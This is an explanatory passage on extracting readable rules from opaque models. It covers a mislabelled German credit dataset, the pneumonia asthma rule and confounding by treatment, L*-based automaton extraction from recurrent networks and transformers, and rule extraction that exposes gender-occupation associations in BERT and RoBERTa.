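| Checking account below 0 DM | No checking account with the bank |
| Checking account between 0 and 200 DM | Balance at zero or overdrawn |
| Rents their home | Lives rent-free |
| Property is "car or other" | Building-society savings or life insurance |
| At present address for at most 3 years | At present address for less than 7 years |
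| Loan for a new car | Loan for "other" purposes |

Only the conditions about the loan's length and the applicant's age keep their meaning. The rule is about people who have no account with the bank and live rent-free, but its labels describe people who are overdrawn and rent their homes. A lender could easily believe that such people are risky, and so would have no reason to question the rule. Comparing the rules with domain knowledge exposed the mislabelled category that produced an absurd rule but missed the ones that produced believable rules.

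Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem either, because renaming a category doesn't change a model's predictions. In *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, Raco repeats the warning that the wrong code table makes the data unsuitable for interpretable machine learning experiments.

Simple counts would have raised suspicion about the old labels. Under those labels, 96% of the borrowers were foreign workers, which is hardly credible for a bank in southern Germany. The old labels also imply, contradictorily, that about 71% of borrowers owned their homes but only 28% owned real estate. With the corrected labels, the figures are 11% and 15%. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes such labeling mistakes as a "documentation debt" that still affects research on algorithmic fairness.

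### Finding the cause of a surprising rule

A rule that contradicts an expert can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The extraction | Give the opaque model real cases that meet the rule's conditions. If its answers differ from the rule's, the rule misdescribes the model. |
| The model | Compare the model's answers with the true outcomes of similar cases kept out of training. If they often disagree, the model is wrong about this group. |
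| The documentation | Compare the labels with the original records, and check whether the counts are plausible and consistent. |
| The data | Find out how cases entered the dataset and who recorded the outcomes, then look for the pattern in data collected differently. |
| The expert's belief | See whether the pattern persists in new, correctly labelled data without the original dataset's flaws. If it does, the belief needs revising. |

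Checking the documentation early makes sense. Otherwise the bank could collect another thousand loans, use the same wrong code table and find the same pattern, which would look like evidence against the expert.

Of the 40 loans covered by the credit-history rule, 25 were bad. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 78% for the true rate in the sampled population, far above the 29% among all other borrowers. The pattern is therefore in the records and not an artifact of the support vector machine or RIPPER. Confirming that the support vector machine rejected these applicants would still require its predictions for the 40 loans. The pattern looked absurd because of the code table.

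Property is harder to explain because correcting its labels produced an unexpected result. Under the old labels, as a lender would expect, 21% of loans to owners of real estate went bad, compared with 44% of loans to people with no known property. The correction swaps these two labels, so owners of real estate now have the 44% rate. Szepannek and Lübke saw no plausible business reason for this and removed the feature from their scorecard.

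The pattern may come from how the bank selected its customers. The dataset contains only people who received a loan, and the bank may have accepted applicants without property only if they were reliable in other ways. Owners of real estate may also have taken out larger or longer loans. Monotonicity concerns applicants who are otherwise alike, so a higher overall rate among owners doesn't violate it. Comparing owners and non-owners with similar loans would test the second explanation, but testing the first would require data on rejected applicants. Removing the feature made the scorecard easier to defend but didn't establish whether the lenders were wrong about property.

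## Pneumonia risk: the rule that asthma lowers the danger

The German credit-history rule looked absurd because of a wrong code table. In a better-known case from the 1990s, a program learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This time the labels were right and the pattern was apparently real, but a hospital that acted on it could have endangered patients with asthma. People often attribute the rule to a neural network, but it came from a different model.

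### Eight models for predicting death

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died in hospital. Each record had 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

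The network was small, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The models compared with it included a rule learner and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure, since a model that predicts survival for every patient is right 89% of the time. The researchers instead counted deaths among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% died. At cutoffs from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models would take at least 27,000 cases, and in some comparisons more than two million.

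*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which looks back on the project, reports a much wider gap. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not.

Those figures match the results of *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a separate study of 2,287 patients that also counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as bad outcomes. The rule learner scored 0.851, close to the best network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but fell to 0.774 with all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its features. On the larger dataset, Caruana and colleagues reported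 that the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

### Where the asthma rule came from

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One program generated many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then high risk". A second program chose a subset that kept the penalty for errors low, and a vote among the chosen rules classified each patient.

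The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" group to die. The rules met that target when the researchers set the penalty for labelling a patient who died as "low risk" at 30 times the penalty for labelling a survivor as "high risk". With this setting, the rules placed 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group. Their overall accuracy was only 45%, because they labelled most of the survivors "high risk".

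In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, recalled that after the rule learner produced the asthma rule, the team asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk cases, often in intensive care. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Caruana said that the patients with asthma were almost half as likely to die as the others.

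Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the rule, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. The 2015 paper presents the doctors' explanation as fact, but none of these accounts reports a test of it. Another explanation is possible because everyone in the dataset was a hospital inpatient. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, the asthma patients in the dataset will be less ill on average than the others. The other features would capture only part of that difference. Comparing how often each group went into intensive care would be a first test of the doctors' explanation.

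### Correct predictions that are unsafe to act on

A model trained on hospital records estimates patients' risk under the care they actually received. With two kinds of care, the risk for patients with asthma is

P(death) = P(intensive care) × P(death with intensive care) + P(ordinary care) × P(death with ordinary care)

Suppose patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death with intensive care and 20% with ordinary care, and 90% of them get intensive care. Their overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 11% of other patients die, a model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma is correct. But a hospital that used this prediction as a reason to withhold intensive care would raise their risk to 20%. This is confounding by treatment, because asthma affects the care patients get, and that care affects whether they survive.

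Testing on held-out patients can't reveal the problem, because those patients received the same kind of care as the ones in the training data.

Both early papers state their assumption that inpatients with a very low risk of death would also be safe at home. This assumption may fail for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical.

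The 2005 study included people treated at home but still needed a similar assumption. Its best network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent home only 280, also with five bad outcomes. The network therefore seemed able to reduce hospital admissions without causing more bad outcomes. However, 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

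Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs should keep the pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not rely on it.

### Whether the network had learned it

The team chose logistic regression over the network for use on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that they could have dealt with the asthma pattern, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its asthma weight was visible and easy to change. The eight models had performed similarly, so the choice probably reduced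 accuracy only slightly.

Nobody extracted the asthma rule from the network, but in an article for Dell, Kathryn Nave credits the network with predicting that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly. She also gives its accuracy as 98.5%, which seems to come from the death rate of under 1.5% among the safest 30% of patients, a result that applied to all eight models.

The rule learner had learned the pattern, and Caruana inferred from this that the network had too. He and his colleagues called this certain in 2015. In his 2017 account he was "pretty sure", but in his slides from the same year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, he wrote "probably". In the 2018 podcast he said "I assume".

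The inference is reasonable because asthma was one of the network's inputs, two other models had found the pattern in the records, and a near-halving of risk is a large effect. But if few patients had asthma, a network could fail to learn the effect and lose little accuracy. It could also predict lower risk, on average, for patients with asthma only because they were younger, without using the asthma input. Another input, the number of diseases, also counted asthma, so the network could have split the effect between the two inputs.

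The team could have tested the inference by querying the network. For each of the 4,352 test patients, they could have switched asthma on or off in the record, adjusted the number of diseases to match, and compared the predictions. If switching asthma on usually lowered the predicted risk, that would have shown that the network had learned the pattern.

That test works only for a pattern somebody already suspects. Extraction could have pointed to others, using a method such as Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik had published in 1996. A decision tree extracted from the network might have shown that chest pain or heart disease lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could then have questioned it. But a small tree leaves out features that change few predictions, so the network could still have been unsafe even if nothing in the tree looked alarming.

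### An additive model that doctors can edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, using the original training and test sets. The model had one term for each of the 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

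The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana later said that heart disease looked even more protective than asthma. He and his colleagues suspected the same cause, since someone who has had a heart attack is likely to call an ambulance quickly when their chest feels wrong. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team could not have found these patterns by reading its rules. Whether the old network had learned them can again only be inferred.

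The heart-rate curve also exposed a quirk in the records. It had an odd flat stretch, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. A doctor who entered a normal rate of 80 would be giving the model a value that never appeared in its training data.

The total of a patient's terms, the risk score, becomes a probability through the formula

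risk = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

The table shows three versions of the asthma term for a patient whose other terms add up to a score of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The sizes of the terms are made up.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7, as learned | −2.9 | 5% |
| 0, after a doctor deletes it | −2.2 | 10% |
| +0.5, after a doctor redraws it | −1.7 | 15% |

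The edit leaves every other term unchanged, but choosing the new value is harder. If nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, the records contain little evidence about how they would fare without it, so the doctor has to rely on other knowledge. The edited model will probably also score worse on the test set, because the edit removes a pattern that correctly predicts those patients' outcomes. A hospital therefore can't use test accuracy to judge the edit.

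Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, because related features such as wheezing could then take over part of the pattern, and no single term would be left to correct. Even with the column in place, related terms may capture some of the effect, so a doctor should check them after editing. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the terms describe correlations, not causes, and that some would change if the researchers added or removed other features.

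Reading every term is impractical in larger models, such as the same paper's hospital readmission model, which has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. The researchers suggest looking instead at the terms that matter most for each patient. In this model, 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk of readmission. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week. A hospital that cut back their visits because the model rated them low-risk would repeat the asthma mistake.

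### Distilling a network and comparing it with the outcomes

The 2015 model learned from patients' recorded outcomes rather than a network's outputs. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Sarah Tan, Caruana and colleagues instead used pedagogical extraction, training additive models to copy neural networks on several datasets, including the pneumonia records.

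The new pneumonia network had two hidden layers of 512 units. The network and its additive copy both had an AUC of 0.822. Their risk scores typically differed by about 0.35, so where the network predicted a 10% risk, the copy might give 7% or 14%. The copy therefore matched the network's individual predictions only roughly, though a term that averages over many patients can still be accurate.

An experiment on the same data showed that the copies could pick up features of the network. Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rate after grouping the values into ranges, then gave the copy the ungrouped values. The copy's curves had steps near the edges of the ranges, which came from the network's outputs, since the copy never saw the grouped data. They did not report the asthma term, so their results don't show whether networks trained on these records learn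 the asthma pattern.

They did follow up one surprise in credit data. The organisers of a lending competition had encouraged entrants to make their models monotone in 16 features. In the copy, 15 had the expected effect, but the number of months since the borrower last opened an account had the opposite effect. The researchers then varied that feature in the network's own inputs, and 70% of the predictions moved in the unexpected direction. The pneumonia team could have combined extraction and direct queries in the same way.

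In another 2018 paper, Tan, Caruana and two colleagues proposed distill-and-compare, which fits one additive model to the opaque model's scores and another to the real outcomes, using the same people and features. If the first model gives young defendants a much higher risk than the second does, for example, the opaque model may be overstating their risk. The method needs only a set of recorded scores from the opaque model, so an auditor who can't query that model can still use it.

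This makes it suitable for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and Caruana said in the podcast that courts had repeatedly upheld the company's right not to disclose it. The researchers applied distill-and-compare to data on COMPAS scores that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Florida. A statistical test indicated that the data probably lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS uses.

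Missing features make the differences between the two models harder to interpret. Suppose a score penalises unemployment, the auditor has no employment data, and young defendants are more often unemployed. The model fitted to the scores will then attribute part of the unemployment penalty to youth. The outcome data can also mislead, because court records show who was caught and charged, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

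Applying the method to the pneumonia network could have shown whether Caruana's inference was right. If asthma lowered the risk only in the model fitted to the outcomes, the network had not learned the pattern, and would have been safer for patients with asthma than a more accurate model. If asthma lowered the risk equally in both models, the network had learned the pattern, but an auditor looking only for differences between the models would not have noticed the problem. A doctor would have had to read the asthma term itself and recognize that acting on it was dangerous.

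## Recurrent networks and formal languages: checking against a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of correct rules for who dies of pneumonia, so a doctor reading rules extracted from a pneumonia model can only judge whether they look plausible. Formal languages avoid this problem because each is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "all strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain 000". Researchers can train a network on strings labelled by that rule, extract rules from the network and compare the two. If the extracted rules classify a string differently from the true rule, running the network on that string shows whether the network learned something else or the extraction went wrong.

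### Automata and recurrent networks

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The automaton accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. Every regular language has a single smallest automaton, so researchers can check an extracted automaton by reducing it to its smallest form and comparing the result with the smallest automaton for the correct language.

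A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. Its state is a vector (a list of numbers), and after each symbol it computes a new vector from the old one and that symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the vector into "accept" or "reject". LSTMs and GRUs are two widely used types whose units learn how much of the old vector to keep. The vector can take a practically unlimited number of values, so a small automaton can describe a network only if many different vectors lead to the same behaviour.

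Most experiments use seven languages of 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. An automaton needs no more than five states to recognize any of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that such simple tests are useful because with real-world data, nobody may know the correct automaton, or even whether there is one.

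### Grouping the network's states

In the 1990s Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted automata by dividing the network's state vectors into groups and treating each group as one state. They ran the network on strings, recorded the transitions between groups that each symbol caused, and merged states that behaved identically. The method uses the network's activations, so it isn't pedagogical. Wang and colleagues call it "compositional" because it builds rules from a whole hidden layer, and reserve "decompositional" for methods that build rules from individual units.

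Omlin and Giles formed the groups by dividing the range of every number in the vector into equal intervals. Two intervals give 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible groups for a vector of 8 numbers, and more than 10<sup>15</sup> for a vector of 50. Other researchers used clustering programs such as k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by distance. In both cases the researcher fixes the groups before extraction starts. If one group mixes vectors that behave differently, the automaton will be wrong, and neither method corrects it.

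### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton by sending an oracle two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies.

L* works out the states by comparing the answers strings get when they are continued. Two strings belong to the same state if every continuation gives the same answer after both. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the theorem behind this: a language is regular exactly when its strings fall into finitely many such groups, and these groups are the states of the smallest automaton.

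One example is the language of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. L* keeps an observation table, with strings as rows and continuations as columns. It starts with the empty string as its only state and the empty continuation as its only column.

1. L* asks about the empty string and its two extensions, "a" and "b". The answers are yes, no and yes.
2. The row for "b" matches the row for the empty string, so reading a "b" leads back to the first state. The row for "a" matches no existing state, so L* makes it a second state.
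3. L* asks about the extensions of "a". The answers are yes for "aa" and no for "ab", and both match existing rows.
4. Every extension now leads to a known state, so L* builds the automaton and makes an equivalence query. The oracle confirms that it is correct.

| String | Followed by nothing: in the language? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Even (start, accepting) |
| a | No | Odd |
| b | Yes | Even |
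| aa | Yes | Even |
| ab | No | Odd |

Five membership queries and one equivalence query were enough. L* needs a counterexample if the language instead contains the strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three. Neither "a" nor "aa" is in this language, so L* at first puts them in the same state and proposes an automaton that accepts only strings without any a's. If the oracle returns "aaa" as a counterexample, L* adds the continuation "a" as a second column. Adding "a" to the end of "a" gives a string outside the language, but adding it to "aa" gives a string in the language, so L* separates the two and finds the third state.

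L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the total length of the counterexamples. Without queries, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, so no fast general method is known. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that L* is correct. But L* relies on an oracle that answers both kinds of question correctly, and a neural network can answer only the first kind.

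### Finding counterexamples in a network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained recurrent network as the oracle. They answer a membership query by running the network on the string. To answer an equivalence query, they would have to compare the network with the proposed automaton on infinitely many strings. Testing random strings can take a long time to find a difference if the two rarely disagree.

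They therefore build a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's state vectors. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs starts with all the vectors in one region and splits a region only when particular strings show that it is too coarse. The program explores the rough automaton and the proposed one side by side, shortest strings first, and looks for two kinds of conflict.

- **The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently.** That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its proposal.
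- **Two strings reach the same region of the network but different states of the proposed automaton.** L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so some continuation must separate the two states. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton about either one, the program has found a counterexample. If it agrees about both, the network does treat the strings differently, and a support vector machine splits the region.

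With the even-a's automaton, for example, the empty string and "a" both start in the network's single region, although the automaton puts them in different states. If the network accepts the empty string and rejects "a", the program splits the region.

Extraction ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. The rough automaton's transitions are based on one sample vector per region, and other vectors in the region may behave differently. To avoid stopping too early, the researchers supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split much finer than the later ones.

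### Small automata from well-trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages and recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. They then trained nine GRUs on random languages that use three letters and have smallest automata of ten states. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols.

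Extraction finished with exactly the right language for 36 of 54 GRUs and LSTMs. For one network, it stopped too early, on an automaton with only two states. That network was one of a group of three whose automata had an average fidelity of 93% on strings of ten symbols. If the other two automata were perfect, the two-state one had a fidelity of about 79%.

When the researchers tried Omlin and Giles's equal-interval method on the GRUs for the ten-state languages, they couldn't extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

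Balanced parentheses are a harder test because the language isn't regular. An automaton has to count the open parentheses, and with a fixed number of states it can count only to a fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings each, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep and lowercase letters scattered among them. L* produced a series of automata, each correct to a greater depth than the last. Within 400 seconds it reached depth 8 for both networks, with 99.98% fidelity on the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, it reached only depths 2 and 3, with fidelities of 87% and 94%.

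### Perfect scores and wrong languages

The GRU had classified all its training strings correctly. But near the end of the extraction, the program found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted, while the random search never found such a string.

The other networks, shown in the table, had also not learned the language, although each scored 100% on its 2,000 separate test strings. The extractions all ran out of time after 400 seconds, so the final column describes the last automaton that L* proposed.

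| Language | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepted | Last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 states, fidelity near chance |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 states, 100% fidelity on training strings |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | [S, | 441 states, 100% fidelity on training strings |

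The program found "25.net" within a few seconds. The network had evidently not learned that an email address needs an @ sign. The 38 characters in this language form about three billion six-character strings, so the training set could include only a tiny fraction of them. The test strings couldn't reveal this error because the researchers had generated them the same way as the training strings. Testing on held-out pneumonia patients failed to reveal the danger of the asthma rule for a similar reason.

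A counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree, and either one may be wrong. The program generated seven counterexamples for the email network, which had misclassified three of them. Determining which one is wrong requires the true answer, which is easy to get for email addresses. In medicine, a doctor would have to judge each case.

The digits example is the most worrying for anyone who uses extracted rules to check a network. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced the correct seven-state automaton. Someone who stopped there would have seen a correct set of rules and approved the network. The program searched for another 85 seconds before it found "aca11", which the network accepted although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The network also accepted "blw11" but rejected "dnm11" and "bzm11", so its mistakes followed no obvious pattern.

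This irregularity helps explain why the automaton grew to 118 states. Each state in an automaton L* proposes reflects a real difference in how the network classifies some strings. The correct automaton has only seven states, so the size of the extracted one is itself a sign that the network learned something more complicated than the language. But the larger automaton is much harder to read, so the counterexamples are more useful to a person checking the network.

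### Which languages are hard to extract

Wang and colleagues compared five types of recurrent network on the Tomita languages. They trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training strings and used k-means to group the state vectors. For each combination of network type and language, they extracted 130 automata by varying the starting vector and the number of groups.

They expected a language to be harder if small changes to a string often change the answer. The last column below gives the average number of symbols that must change to switch a string of length 14 between accepted and rejected.

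| Language | Rule | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 4.00 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 1.75 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.30 |
| 4 | No "000" | 1.22 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 1.00 |
| 6 | The numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three | 1.00 |

In language 5, changing any single symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable, so the network must track every symbol. Only two types of network yielded correct automata for languages 5 and 6. Both multiply the old state by the new input, while simpler networks add the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction may have failed for LSTMs and GRUs because their state vectors don't form clusters that k-means can separate.

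Yet Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automata for both languages from GRUs. The two studies trained their networks differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the clustering caused much of the difficulty and that the GRUs had learned the languages well enough.

The study also shows that high accuracy can be misleading. For language 2, one of the simpler network types produced automata with close to 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were exactly right. Language 2 accepts just one of the 16,384 strings of length 14, so an automaton that rejects everything classifies about 99.99% of them correctly.

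### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute each output using all the earlier symbols, rather than passing a state vector from one symbol to the next. In 2024, two groups adapted the method of Weiss and colleagues to them. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun first approximate the transformer with a model that has a running state, then extract an automaton from that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton matches the states of the intermediate model and not those of the transformer. They skip the intermediate model and treat the transformer's last internal vector before the output as its state.

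The tests used small one-layer transformers, with three training runs for each of seven languages. For the six languages that the transformers could learn, extraction recovered the correct automaton in 17 of 18 runs. They could not learn the seventh, parity, which consists of the strings with an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs only two states to recognize parity, but the transformers answered correctly for an average of about 17 symbols, and by the end of 100-symbol strings they did no better than chance.

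Even so, extraction returned the correct parity automaton in two of the three runs, each time in under a quarter of a second. The search had apparently examined only short strings, on which the transformer was right. Someone checking the automaton would have concluded that the transformer could compute parity. Fidelity on long strings was only about 50%, so measuring it would have revealed the problem.

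Extraction was more informative when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the transformers' accuracy at the end of the test strings fell to zero, while the extracted automata had 100% fidelity. The automata lacked the state that should permanently reject a string once it contains a 0. The transformers had learned to accept every string because their training data included none with a 0.

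Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract short programs instead of automata. They translate a transformer's weights into a programming language whose operations correspond to the transformer's, then delete the lines that have little effect on the output. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced a program of 16 million lines to three.

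The program for parentheses nested up to four deep counts opening and closing parentheses and allows another opening parenthesis only while fewer than four are open. This rule is easier to read than a diagram with a state for each depth.

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of the inputs. On tasks such as sorting and copying, extraction succeeded for all eight tasks that transformers could still do on longer strings and failed for the other three. On formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 that transformers could still handle on longer strings and for none of the other three. A failed extraction is therefore only a weak warning about the model, since five of the eight failures on formal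 languages involved models that handled longer strings well. Extraction also failed for every model that did not handle longer strings well, which leaves an inspector without rules for the models that most need checking.

### Where the methods stop scaling

Language models have far larger vocabularies than these test languages. L* tests every possible next symbol from every state. With 100 states, two symbols give 200 extensions for each column of the table, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives five million. A language model would probably also need more than 100 states.

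*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) studies a numerical version of the observation table. Its rows are the beginnings of strings, its columns are continuations, and each entry is the number the model outputs for the combined string. The number of independent rows gives the number of states needed by a weighted automaton, which attaches a number to each transition. For two symbols and beginnings of up to ten symbols, the table has 2,047 rows. For 50,000 tokens and beginnings of only three tokens, it has more than 10<sup>14</sup>. Agarwal and colleagues analyse single-layer transformers, and the computation required has kept them from trying the method on real language models.

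Nested structure can also make an automaton too large to read. With one type of bracket, the automaton only has to track how many are open, so each extra level of depth adds one state. With two types, it has to track the order in which they were opened, and ten levels require 2,047 states, plus one for rejected strings. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a broader class of nested languages. A deep transformer avoids this growth by processing one level of nesting after another, so even a model that has learned such a language perfectly may have no automaton small enough to read.

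Some researchers therefore place restrictions on the language model. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, learn automata whose states give probabilities for the next symbol, but their algorithm works only if the model is regular in a sense that extends the ordinary definition. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies such automata to language models with constraints on their output.

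Language models can also give inconsistent answers to membership queries. *CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model to turn instructions for a robot or other agent into an automaton. The system reconciles conflicting answers, then carries out the plan and uses any failure as a counterexample. The resulting automaton describes the task rather than what the language model has learned.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata without queries, in milliseconds, from logs of the steps that language-model agents have taken. The automata can be used to predict an agent's next step and to flag runs that are likely to fail. But because a log contains only situations that have already come up, an automaton built from it can't show how the agent would act in a new one. L* can query a network about strings that nobody has tried, as it did with "25.net".

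## Language-model classifiers: compact rules over internal signals

Companies use language models to sort text, for example to filter spam or find abusive comments. Extracting a tree or rule list from such a classifier is difficult because its input is a sequence of words, with no obvious features like the age or blood pressure measurements in a patient's record. Researchers first have to find readable conditions to put in the rules.

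The simplest condition is that a particular word appears in the text. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such conditions on six language-model classifiers, each of which sorts texts into two classes. For each classifier, they picked the 16 words whose presence best separated its predictions and fitted a scorecard to them. Average fidelity was 71.7%, compared with about 54% for always giving the more common answer. Fidelity was high for spam in text messages (92.3%) but low for toxic comments (61.0%), since people can be abusive without using any common abusive word. On five of the tasks, doubling the number of words to 32 raised average fidelity only from 72.8% to 74.6%.

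Researchers have tried to get around this problem either by restricting the text to a template with a few blanks or by looking for conditions inside the model.

### Rules about a single sentence

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) studies how language models link gender with occupation. The researchers tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are models that fill in missing words. They gave each model sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer" and recorded whether it preferred "He" or "She" for the blank. The template has five options for the period, nine for the place and ten for the occupation, so 24 yes/no conditions, one per option, describe any sentence.

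The researchers extracted Horn rules. In a Horn rule, a set of conditions either implies one conclusion or can never occur together. "If A, then B or C" is not a Horn rule because it has two possible conclusions. The researchers adapted a 1992 algorithm by Angluin and colleagues that, like L*, uses membership and equivalence queries. In place of each equivalence query, they compared the proposed rules with the model on a batch of random sentences. The original algorithm may never finish if Horn rules can't fully describe the model. If its equivalence queries are answered correctly, the adapted version always finishes and returns the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for the model.

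Blum and colleagues ran the extraction ten times on each of four models. In the runs with up to 200 equivalence queries, the same five rules appeared every time: nurses are never male, and priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are never female. Place and period of birth hardly mattered. For the two smaller models, nurse was the only occupation with a rule excluding men, although a simpler test had shown that these models also tended to predict "She" for dancers, singers and fashion designers.

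In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extracted decision trees from the same four models, using eight occupations. Their program, TREPAC, has the model label a random sample of sentences and grows a tree on the answers. They chose the sample sizes to guarantee a minimum fidelity under certain assumptions. Occupation again mattered most. Half of the common rules they counted in the trees predicted "she" for nurses, followed by "he" for industrialists (18%), footballers (16%) and boxers (12%). Trees with 18 questions matched every answer in the samples, though the RoBERTa models generally needed larger trees than the BERT models for the same error.

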